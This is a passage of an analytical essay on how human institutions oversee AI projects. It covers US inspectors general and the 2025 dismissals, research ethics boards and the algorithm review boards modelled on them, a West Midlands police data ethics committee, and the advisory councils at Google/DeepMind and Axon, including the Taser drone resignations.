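Only about a third of the closed recommendations were closed within a year. The usual wait is probably longer than these figures suggest, because they leave out recommendations that are still open. An AI system can go through several versions in that time, so a recommendation about a particular model may be obsolete before anyone acts on it. Recommendations about who reviews AI, and how, should stay relevant longer.

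The shares also don't show how many recommendations agencies eventually carry out. GAO tracks this for its own recommendations. MeriTalk reported that, as of November 2023, agencies across the government had carried out 75% of the recommendations GAO had made four years earlier, and the Pentagon had carried out 69%. The rate for IG recommendations may be higher or lower, but their legal status is similar, since neither IGs nor GAO can force agencies to act.

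The law requires agencies to report each year on outstanding recommendations from inspectors general and the GAO, as the Justice Department does in its *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026). An ethics council's advice normally leaves no such record.

### The dismissals of 2025

Early in his second term, President Trump removed 18 IGs without giving Congress the required notice. He told reporters, "some people thought that some were unfair or some were not doing their job". He dismissed 11 of the 13 Cabinet department IGs, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

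A group of the dismissed IGs sued. In September 2025 a federal judge found the removals unlawful but did not order reinstatement at that stage of the case, because the president could have given notice and removed them again 30 days later. On that reasoning, the notice rule gives Congress a month to object but the IG no right to stay.

The government can also change an office through appointments. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* is the most detailed report on this, based partly on accounts from 11 current and former staff. Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to the Secretary of Veterans Affairs before she became his department's IG. She ended the office's public early alerts about urgent problems after the secretary's staff complained that the alerts were a distraction. Drafts that NOTUS obtained show she cut entire sections about the loss of primary care doctors from one report. Mason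 says the sections were outside that report's scope, the alerts had little impact and she alone makes the final decisions. A White House spokesperson called the new IGs highly qualified.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any single cut to a draft was improper, since inspectors general have always edited their staff's work. But an inspector general who came from the secretary's staff and changes her office's practices at his request fits the definition of capture fairly well.

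Some IGs have also had trouble getting information. The DHS inspector general reported that the department had delayed or denied more than 20 of his office's requests within six months in 2025, sometimes citing "management preference". The Education Department's IG devoted a section of one report to what the department had withheld. An IG's legal right to all records is weaker when an agency can ignore it and the IG can only complain to the agency's head or to Congress. An IG who asked for a vendor's AI test results would depend on the same right, though none of these disputes was about AI.

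### Money and output

IGs share a central body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which trains staff, sets standards and runs oversight.gov, where most IG reports are published. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release CIGIE's funds. CIGIE effectively shut down for more than a month, and oversight.gov went offline along with several IG websites, including pages where the public reports fraud. The budget office released money in November. The budget office also writes the rules on federal use of AI, so it could cut off the public's main source of audits of how agencies follow those rules. House Republicans have since advanced a bill to abolish CIGIE and move some of its work to the budget office.

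The White House has also proposed cutting the IGs' budgets. Its plan for fiscal year 2027 would give the offices in Cabinet departments an average of 12% less than in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Congress has so far declined to cut their average funding.

The output of inspectors general has already fallen. The Partnership for Public Service found that their offices issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026, compared with the average from 2020 to 2024. The Education Department's IG issued 66% fewer audits. By May 2026 the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024.

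I would not attribute all of this to the dismissals. That half-year began with a government shutdown that lasted 43 of its 182 days, which must have taken working time from at least some offices. A short inspection also counts the same as a department-wide audit in these numbers. But the three offices that lost the largest share of staff, at Treasury, Education, and Housing and Urban Development, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, which a shutdown alone would not explain. Nobody has published a similar count for AI audits, but they have continued. The Interior Department OIG's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025) came out six months after the dismissals.

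### Who investigates the inspectors

The Integrity Committee of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) handles complaints about inspectors general (IGs) and their senior staff. Four of its six members are IGs, and the others come from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. When the committee decides to investigate, it asks another IG's office to do so. IGs therefore judge one another, much as members of an ethics council do when they review each other's projects.

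GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), published in June, covers the committee's record. GAO left its own IG out of the review to protect its independence. Between October 2020 and March 2025 the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations.

GAO estimated that 76% of cases missed at least one timing requirement. It excluded two of the 460 cases, for reasons that included classified material, and drew 80 at random from the other 458. One was outside the scope of the review, leaving 79. GAO chose the sample size to make its estimates accurate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, so the true share is probably between 66% and 86%.

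A case counted toward the 76% if it missed any deadline, even a minor one. For example, the committee's lawyers often failed to write up their legal analysis a week before a meeting, sometimes because the chair had let them brief members orally. In about half of cases, the delay came from the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that protects whistleblowers. Each had seven business days to say whether it would take the case. The figure measures punctuality, and a late case may still have reached the right result.

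Other GAO findings worry me more. A single program manager decides which complaints are frivolous. The committee's lawyers are supposed to check those decisions, but they stopped in 2021. GAO also reviewed five completed investigations, chosen for variety, so the results can't be generalized to the rest. The investigations took between 427 and 1,246 days, though the legal limit is 150. The files had no record that anyone had verified the investigators' independence. In four of the five, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' conclusions without fully explaining why.

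CIGIE agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. According to Government Executive's *Who watches the watchdogs?*, CIGIE's chair, Veterans Affairs IG Mason, blamed the problem on the committee's changing leadership and its reliance on other IGs, who have full-time jobs elsewhere. Her explanation is fair, and it would apply to many ethics councils too.

### Late, and short of engineers

Critics can fairly say that IGs respond to AI after the harm is done and lack the technical staff to judge the systems. The record supports the first point. DHS went more than four years without an audit of its 2020 strategy, and the Pentagon's AI office had been running for more than two years before its evaluation came out. IGs can act earlier, and the public alerts that Mason ended were one way to do that. But an IG who advises a project team while it is designing a system will find it harder to criticize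 the system later.

There is less evidence that IGs have the technical skill to oversee AI. The law requires them to have demonstrated ability in fields such as accounting, auditing, law or investigations, but it does not list computing. They can hire engineers, but the Defense evaluators dropped the part of their work that most needed engineers. The reported findings at DHS also concern policies, reviews and records, and reveal little about whether any particular system works.

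An IG can subpoena documents, which internal councils cannot do, and her jurisdiction can extend to contractors. The FBI and the Air Force have both struggled to learn what is inside vendors' AI products. An IG could demand the test results that a vendor never gave the agency, though she would need staff who could interpret them.

Despite the criticism, IGs have supplied much of what outsiders know about internal review of AI. The Justice Department's IG revealed the backlog at the FBI's ethics council, and the DHS IG revealed unfinished privacy reviews. Neither reviewing body had an obvious reason to publicize its backlog. GAO has done similar work on the Pentagon's council but faces some of the same obstacles. One GAO employee told NOTUS that the agency had decided not to start "a couple jobs" in 2025 because they "were not going to go anywhere".

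I think the reply works for councils but not for individual AI systems. A late audit does less harm when it covers a council, because auditors need a few years of its decisions before they can judge it. But a facial recognition system can send police to the wrong person's door on its first day. Someone has to test it before police start using it, and an IG who recommends a fix two years later is too late to do that.

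## Research ethics committees and the AI review boards modelled on them

Hospitals and universities have long had committees that must approve risky work before it begins. In the US, institutional review boards (IRBs) do this for research on people, and many of their members are colleagues of the researchers whose studies they judge. Congress first required them in 1974, two years after a press report revealed that doctors in a government study at Tuskegee, Alabama, had withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for almost thirty years. Some companies, agencies and police forces have since set up similar boards for AI. Unlike most AI councils, IRBs have to follow rules that their institutions' managers didn't write and can't change.

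### Who may vote, and what a vote can stop

The main set of rules is the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 19 other federal departments and agencies apply to research they conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of the products it regulates. Under HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no job or family tie to the institution. A full board can vote only if a majority of its members are present, including a nonscientist, but the member from outside the institution can be absent.

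No member of an institutional review board (IRB) may take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, "except to provide information requested by the IRB". Boards may also invite experts, who can't vote. A board can therefore use insiders' knowledge without giving them a vote. The University of North Carolina's policy, *Office of Human Research Ethics SOP 2102*, requires members to declare such conflicts and leave the room for the discussion and the vote.

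The bar on reviewers with conflicts of interest is harder to apply when reviewers and researchers belong to the same small field. Some members of the National Cancer Institute's review board for pediatric cancer studies were also investigators in the Children's Oncology Group, which runs such trials. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule, had to decide when these members had a conflict. It eventually accepted, with changes, criteria that narrowed what counted as one. A strict reading might have excluded many of the people best able to judge the studies. AI companies would face the same difficulty, since few people outside a lab understand its newest models.

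An IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. The institution's officials can block a study the board has approved, but can't approve one it has refused. The FBI's council also votes, but under a policy the bureau can rewrite.

The rules make approval easier than refusal in one respect, because a single experienced member can approve certain low-risk studies but only the full board can refuse one.

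The board's work continues after approval. Researchers must report any proposed change and wait for permission, unless subjects are in immediate danger. The board reviews riskier studies at least once a year and can send someone to observe the research. It must also identify projects where someone other than the researchers should confirm that nothing important has changed. It can halt a study that breaks the board's conditions or is linked to unexpected serious harm. This power was still in the regulations in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*. The board's minutes must record the number of votes on each side and the reasons for any refusal, and federal officials can inspect and copy them.

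### How well the boards work

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes an undercover test by GAO. Investigators made up a device to help women heal after surgery, modelling it on the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. They forged a researcher's medical license and résumé and sent the study plan to three commercial IRBs.

One of the three boards approved the study unanimously after asking for minor edits, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device, and the board didn't check the FDA's online database, which had no record of the clearance. An employee of another board called the plan "junk", and a member of the third called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". ProPublica identified the board that approved the study as Coast IRB in Colorado,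 which later closed.

GAO also set up a fake IRB with no medical expertise and only a mailbox for an address. It advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery.

The investigators picked boards with light paperwork, so the test can't show how often boards make such mistakes, but it does show how far they can disagree about the same plan. Such disagreement has since become harder to notice, because since 2020 a single board has generally reviewed each study that several US institutions conduct together with HHS support. This avoids a lot of repeated work, and the funding agency has to choose or accept the board. But if that board misses a danger, there may be no stricter board at another hospital to catch it.

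Even when conflict-of-interest rules are binding, committee members don't always follow them. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) cites a survey of university IRB members that Eric Campbell and colleagues published in 2015. Among members who reported conflicts, 20% did not always disclose them, down from 45% in 2005, and 25% had voted on a study in which they had one. Members were describing their own behavior, so the true figures may be higher.

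The rules cover a member's interest in a study, but they don't require an IRB to manage the interest of the organization that runs the IRB. That conflict also matters a great deal for AI companies. A university earns grants from the research its board approves, and a commercial board earns fees from the companies whose studies it reviews. Ten of the 11 IRBs that GAO interviewed had adopted their own safeguards, such as keeping fundraisers and sales staff off the board, but GAO didn't select them to be representative.

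Commercial boards reviewed 48% of research on certain experimental drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. Private equity firms have invested in these boards, and mergers have reduced their number. Some of the people GAO interviewed said this investment had led to better-trained staff, but most of the experts worried that the boards would put speed and profit ahead of research subjects. Reviewers on a board outside the university avoid the awkwardness of judging a colleague, but a client who dislikes the board's decisions can hire another one.

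Federal inspections are supposed to catch boards that are too lenient, but they reach few boards. OHRP oversees more than 2,000 boards and had three or four staff for compliance work. It completed 88 inspections from fiscal year 2010 through 2021, about seven a year. The FDA averaged 133 a year and found its most serious level of violation in 4% of them. OHRP found that the IRB had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections, but it did only 29 of those and also counted less serious violations. The FDA restricted eight boards during those 12 years, and OHRP restricted none.

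Enforcement can also be slow. In a trial from 2004 to 2009, researchers gave premature babies different levels of oxygen to see which best protected their eyesight. More babies died in the group that received less oxygen. OHRP opened an inspection in 2011 and concluded in 2013 that the consent forms, which the lead university's IRB had approved, had left out foreseeable risks, including death. It then put enforcement on hold until it finished writing guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk, which was still unfinished in January 2023.

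Nobody knows how well IRBs protect people, because neither agency has measured it. Inspectors check whether a board keeps minutes and follows procedures, which even a careless board can do. Protection is difficult to measure, since a study may go well because the researchers were careful or lucky. Experts suggested to GAO that officials could send boards mock studies to see whether they notice the ethical problems. This would resemble the 2009 test, but without the deception.

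GAO recommended that HHS bring people together to look for better measures. HHS did so, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had adopted no new approach. The other three recommendations were still open in December 2025, and HHS attributed some of the delay to staff cuts. The FDA has made more progress. It found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect, and it now plans to inspect each commercial board at least every five years.

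### Review boards for algorithms

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort studied how organizations have adapted review committees to AI in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 17 people, mostly technical staff rather than executives, from companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight worked in organizations with a board that reviewed algorithms, including everyone from a health organization or a financial company.

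| Board's sector | What it reviews | Power to decide | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects selected by risk | None | None specified |
| Technology | Documentation | None | Not yet decided |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote | Approvals, and problems caught before launch |
| Health | Documentation | Unanimous decision | Not yet decided |
| Health | Everything | The co-chairs decide | Tools registered, reviews and their outcomes |
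| Health | Projects whose developers ask for review | None | None specified |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Consensus | No public failures |

Five of the eight boards could stop a project, which is more power than the typical internal council has. The two finance boards were probably the strongest. Both were part of risk-management systems that regulated financial companies already had, and their members were model risk officers who consulted data scientists when needed. This arrangement is similar to that of an IRB.

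One of the health boards drew a third of its members from the organization's leadership. These members, such as the lead data scientist, could easily end up reviewing their own team's work. Hadley and colleagues did not include recusal among the features they compared.

None of the interviewees could name a threshold for success. Their boards mostly counted things such as reviews and registered tools, and two people wanted to track the mistakes that reviewers caught. Like IRBs, these boards lack a good measure of whether they protect anyone. That also threatens their survival. One interviewee said that staff who work on responsible AI are often among the first to lose their jobs, because performance reviews don't record the harms they prevented. Thirteen of the 17 named the tension between responsible AI and profit as a challenge.

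No interviewee thought an IRB was enough to oversee AI. Interviewees pointed out that IRBs cover only research, that data projects are often exempt, and that IRBs aren't designed to monitor a system long-term once it is in use.

Hadley and colleagues concluded that algorithm review boards were among the more effective forms of internal governance, but their evidence is fairly weak. They relied on what a small number of people, generally supportive of such efforts, said about their own workplaces, and they didn't examine any board's decisions. The study is better evidence of how boards are designed than of whether they work.

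### The police ethics committee in the West Midlands

Outsiders can examine the work of one British committee much more closely. In 2019 the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, an elected official who oversees the local police force, set up a data ethics committee to advise on the force's algorithms. It is close to an external review board. Its members include academics and members of the public, but some represent the police or the commissioner. It meets every three months in private, and the commissioner publishes most of its papers and minutes.

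The force's data scientists bring the committee projects such as forecasts of who will reoffend, models of serious violence and analyses of stalking. The committee can advise the police to approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, reject it, or come back with more information. It can also advise on changing or stopping a project already in use. The chief constable and the commissioner make the final decisions.

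For the most detailed study, *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues read the committee's papers and interviewed 26 people: ten committee members, six people from the police and their data lab, and ten community representatives.

The study is an example of self-review. Marion Oswald, who led it, has chaired the committee since it began. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner also lists Claire Paterson-Young, another of the researchers, as a member, although she may have joined after the study. The commissioner's office helped to recruit interviewees. The researchers took some care over these conflicts of interest, for example by having someone else on the team deal with people a colleague already knew. But the study's praise deserves less weight than its criticisms, because the researchers had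 less reason to criticise the committee.

Committee members and police staff widely agreed that the scrutiny was meaningful. One person from the police side said the committee raised questions the lab hadn't thought of. According to Northumbria University, where Oswald works, the committee's work did not impede operational policing.

Members often had to judge a model without knowing how the force would use it, and in July 2021 they complained that this kept them from assessing a model's ethics. The data scientists couldn't always tell them, because operational officers decide how to use the tools. This matters because police could use the same model's forecasts to offer an offender extra support or to send officers to his door.

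The committee also concentrated on privacy and discrimination. Oswald and colleagues searched its minutes and found only one explicit reference to the right to a fair trial and one to the right to life, even though some of the tools predicted who would commit crimes. One member argued that doing the force's legal work was beyond the committee's role.

The committee also did not always get the information it asked for. In 2020 a member requested outside legal advice on a modern slavery project. The reply, published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020), was that the police's own joint legal service had already advised and that it was unclear what a second opinion would add. An IRB could have withheld approval until it received the advice.

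It is harder to establish how often the police took the committee's advice. The researchers chose six of the lab's projects to compare with the committee's recommendations, but only two were live, and confidentiality kept them from seeing one of those. They also looked at a tool for planning around seasonal crime. These cases are enough to find examples of influence but not to calculate a reliable rate. The committee does keep a tracker of its questions and recommendations, which is more than most internal councils offer.

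The more serious gap is in oversight after launch. Interviewees complained that projects did not come back to the committee once officers were using them, and Oswald and colleagues found no clear procedure for bringing them back. The committee has the authority to advise on live systems, but it can't do so if nobody reports how those systems are performing.

The committee has no budget, powers or legal existence of its own, and the commissioner's office provides its staff. West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 12.06.2024* (2024) records that the office had avoided a merger with the regional mayor's office because the commissioner won a court case. At the same meeting, Jonathan Jardine, the commissioner's chief executive, took a seat as the office's senior representative. The committee's future depends on an office it does not control, though none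 of this shows that anyone pressured the committee.

### What carries over to AI

The easiest feature to copy is the rule that members with a stake in a model can provide information about it but not vote on it. The rule adds almost no expense, but it requires enough qualified reviewers with no stake in the model, which a small company may not have. It also doesn't remove the company's interest in releasing the model, which every employee on the board shares to some extent.

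A refusal that managers can't override would be more valuable but harder for a company to copy. Federal regulations give an IRB's refusal its force, and an institution that ignores them risks losing federal research money. A company can promise to respect its board's refusals and later withdraw the promise. Recorded votes and written reasons would at least leave evidence that managers had overruled the board.

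The analogy between research ethics committees and AI review boards is weakest after approval. A clinical trial has a written plan, a list of subjects and usually an end date, so the researchers know when they are changing the trial. An AI system can change without anyone on the project deciding to change it. A vendor may update the model, the people it is used on may change, or staff may start using it for something new. The Common Rule's requirement to report changes before making them doesn't help if the team doesn't notice them. A yearly review is also too slow for a company that releases several new models a year.

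Consent is another difference. Much of an IRB's work is making sure that subjects understand the risks and can refuse them, but a person flagged by a police algorithm can't opt out.

Under the Common Rule, boards also should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. This keeps an IRB from blocking a safe study because members dislike where the results might lead. For AI, it would exclude some of the most important questions. If researchers recruited volunteers to help train a surveillance system, an IRB would consider the risks to the volunteers but not to the people the system would later watch.

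An AI board would therefore need to reopen its approval whenever the model, its purpose or the people it affects change. It would also need to have someone outside the project team check for those changes, as IRBs already can for some studies. Some health and finance organizations in Hadley's study had started to do part of this by tracking how many of their deployed tools had completed quarterly or annual checks. But seven of the 17 interviewees named ongoing monitoring as a challenge, and five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, who had other jobs.

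## Google and Axon: outside advisers whom the company appoints

The West Midlands police committee works for an elected official, but a company that recruits its own outside advisers chooses the members, decides what to show them and can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Google and Axon both appointed such advisers. Google's outside council lasted nine days and reviewed nothing. Axon's ethics board lasted about four years and changed several products before most of its members quit over a drone that would carry a Taser. Neither company gave its advisers the separate legal structure that Meta gave its Oversight Board.

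### DeepMind's undisclosed board

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014, the companies set up an AI ethics board. It reportedly consisted of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis later said he would probably disclose the members' names shortly. In *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council*, Shead (2019) reported that the board was still a mystery five years after the sale.

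Google had explicitly promised that DeepMind's AI would never serve military or weapons purposes, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a former research scientist at the lab. That promise could have given the board important work, but outsiders do not know how often the board met or whether it ever discussed the promise.

A secret board might still give good advice, and its members might speak more frankly if nobody can quote them, but the public would not know if one of them resigned in protest.

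DeepMind had once expected outsiders to review its work, but by 2021 that had changed. Its founders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy from Google. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Hassabis told staff in April that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge identified the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. One of its members was Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, who had moved to Google. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join.

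### The council that lasted nine days

Google made its one public attempt at an outside council in 2019. The year before, staff protests and dozens of resignations had forced it to stop analyzing drone imagery for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google then published AI principles that ruled out surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people.

On 26 March 2019, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members:

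- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson and De Kai, both computer scientists
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a technology company that works in energy and defense

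Two of these appointments caused trouble immediately. Google employees and outside researchers wrote an open letter demanding James's removal because of her positions on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand people had signed by 1 April, and ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reported that the count later passed 2,300. Acquisti resigned, saying that the council wasn't the right forum for him. Bryson remarked that she knew "worse about one of the other people", which was not a very reassuring defence of James or the selection process.

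The second dispute was about Gibbens, who had managed engineering and logistics for the Air Force's Global Hawk drone and supported White House workshops on drones, according to the biographies Google (2019) published. SF Magazine reported that her appointment revived the anger over Project Maven.

Recusal could have addressed the objection to Gibbens, who might have had a commercial interest in some of the council's questions. It would not have addressed the objection to James, which was that Google was treating her views as a legitimate part of an ethics debate. Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives, and there is a reasonable case that a council advising on national policy questions should include conservatives. But the company had picked all eight members, so critics treated each choice as a statement of Google's values.

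On 4 April, Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The company promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

### What power the council would have had

Walker wrote that the council's members would "consider" some of Google's hardest questions, such as facial recognition and fairness, and provide perspectives to inform its work. They were to meet four times in 2019. He did not commit Google to follow their advice, or to ask for it before any particular decision. ITPro described a much stronger role for the council, as a body that would have intervened if a controversy like Maven came up again.

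Google already had three layers of internal review (9to5Google, 2019): a responsible innovation team for daily work and first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the most difficult cases. The outside advisers would have added their opinions, but the executives would still have made the decisions.

Kelsey Piper broke the news of the closure for Vox in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). She called membership an "unpaid, toothless position", in a passage that SF Magazine quotes, and doubted that anyone could understand everything Google was doing from four meetings a year. Her point about time is strong for a company as large as Google. Axon's board met even less often and still influenced the company, but Axon had far fewer products to explain.

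Walker planned to publish a report summarizing the council's discussions, and he encouraged members to share general lessons in their other work. The public might therefore have found out if Google had rejected the council's advice. But Google, as the publisher, would have decided how much the report revealed.

### The executives who review Google's AI now

Google's current system relies on insiders. Google DeepMind (2025) described two councils at the lab, and Google (2026) described two other bodies in its latest responsibility report.

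| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, senior director for responsibility | Reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Analyzes risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and recommends safety measures |
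| Launch Review forum | Part of Google DeepMind | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet | Complements the launch reviews |

Legg's position resembles that of the Pentagon's chief AI officer. By title, he is the lab's senior scientist for AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and he also leads the group that recommends how to make it safe. A recommendation to slow down would apply to the work his post exists to advance.

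Ibrahim's conflict is less direct. As chief operating officer, she is responsible for running the whole organization, including its projects and schedule, and she reports to the executive who wants the models released. King's job is AI responsibility, so she is closer to a second-line specialist than to a program manager. Together they give the council both authority and expertise, but neither is independent of management.

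The Launch Review forum has the most formal power of the four, since Google says it approves releases. The AGI Futures Council is the most unusual, because some of its members are company directors, who can overrule managers. However, these directors discuss executives' plans with those executives in the room, whereas internal auditors can meet with directors alone.

### Projects that internal review has changed or stopped

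Schuett and colleagues credit an earlier internal review body at DeepMind, the Institutional Review Committee, with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The clearest known case of Google abandoning a project after a review involved a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google entered in early 2026 and its proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February it told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cited internal records showing that the decision followed an ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said that it wanted to focus on projects where its models are most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build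 America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

The records show that the review came before the withdrawal, but not that it caused it. If it did, the reviewers talked their company out of a contract that it had a good chance of winning, which few internal councils are known to have done. But the public learned of the review only because someone showed the records to reporters. By giving a different reason for withdrawing, Google also avoided setting a precedent that staff could cite against the next weapons project.

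The next deal came in April, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reported that the company signed one day after more than 580 employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse. The contract includes a line that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But these guardrails are advisory, and Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

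It is unclear whether any of Google's councils reviewed this contract. Even careful reviewers would have had trouble, because they can judge a drone contest from its description but can't weigh the harms of uses that the customer hasn't chosen yet and may classify.

The standard for such reviews had also changed. In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He has defended the new approach by saying that the world has become more dangerous, democracies face serious threats, and companies need to work with governments. He also says the principles have always required that benefits "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". Turner replies that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later.

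The change makes it harder for a reviewer on a council of executives to block a project. Under a fixed ban, the reviewer only has to show that the project is a weapon, but when the test weighs benefits against harms, the reviewer has to win an argument with colleagues who want the contract and usually know more about its benefits.

Turner tried to add a stronger check before the Pentagon deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal for a Defense AI Review Body of seven senior staff, reporting to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. It would only have given advice, with a delay of at most ten days, but its members would have had some protection. A yearly report to AI employees would have disclosed any overrides by executives. To dissolve the body, executives would have had to give notice and disclose its unresolved findings.

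This design still left some conflicts of interest. Google Cloud, which sells to the government, would have had two of the seven seats, and members would have withdrawn only from their own deals. Dean also co-leads Gemini, Google's main AI model program, so the body would have answered to one of the people who build the AI. Turner chose him because he believed Pichai would listen to someone so hard to replace. That is an advantage, but it makes the design depend on Dean's willingness to use his influence.

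According to Turner, Dean did not take up the idea of heading the body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their reports said an answer would take months, and the company signed the deal first. This is Turner's own account of a dispute he lost, and he says readers should weight his descriptions of private conversations accordingly.

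### Axon's board and the face recognition ban

Axon, which changed its name from Taser in 2017, makes electroshock weapons, body cameras and software that stores police evidence. It says more than 95% of state and local police agencies in the US use its technology. Its AI ethics board included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Barry Friedman, who founded the Policing Project at New York University's law school, chaired the board.

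In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras, and Axon agreed. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the concern was whether the company could introduce the technology responsibly. Face recognition could lead an officer to stop the wrong person, and it would also let cameras meant to record the police be used to watch the public.

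The ban was valuable because Axon sells to so many police forces that its choice affected what most American officers could wear. But Axon kept the right to decide later that the technology was ready, so the ban was conditional. In 2025 and 2026, when the board that had advised against face recognition on body cameras no longer existed, Axon went back to testing it, including with police in Edmonton, Canada.

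### The Taser drone

For more than a year, the board examined a plan for drones armed with Tasers. Under the version it reviewed, police would use the drone only when it might save them from firing a gun. Even with that limit, the members voted 8 to 4 against a pilot study, a few weeks before the announcement that ended the board. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

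On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon would place the drones in schools and other public places in advance, and AI surveillance cameras would help activate them.

This was a very different product from the one the board had considered. WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* quotes Friedman as saying that Axon never asked the board to review any use in schools. Smith, the chief executive, had already described the idea in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, which contains a fictional scene in which a Taser drone stops a shooting at a daycare center. The board therefore spent a year on a limited police tool after he had published a much more ambitious plan.

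The board learned of the announcement only two days in advance, according to flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*, a blog post that summarizes reporting by the news site Protocol. Friedman told The Markup that he "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Smith went ahead. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that he defended the decision by saying the drone could save lives and the public needed to hear the idea as part of the debate on school safety.

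Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that Axon had rejected their advice before and that they had joined knowing their role was advisory. They objected to Axon bypassing its commitment to consult them, and to a plan built on the constant surveillance they had warned against for years.

The vote count supports their explanation. Sources give the board 11, 12 or 13 members, but 12 fits a vote of 8 to 4. If so, at least one person who had supported the pilot also resigned. Members who disagreed about the drone could still object to learning about the company's plans from a press announcement they had no chance to change.

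### What the protests achieved

Axon paused the drone program within days. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that the company said its announcement had been meant to start a conversation. The resignations probably contributed a lot to the pause, since they shifted attention from the product to the company's disregard for its own advisers. But Axon gave up little by pausing, because it had no product on sale and Smith had told the public that a Taser drone might still be years away.

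The pause also did not end the program. In April 2023, Axon's leaders wrote that they saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero already had a device for some of its machines that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. In September, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but was at an early stage and had nothing for sale. It said interest was greatest in public safety uses that could save the lives of officers and the public. This was closer to the idea the board had studied than to the one Smith had announced after Uvalde.

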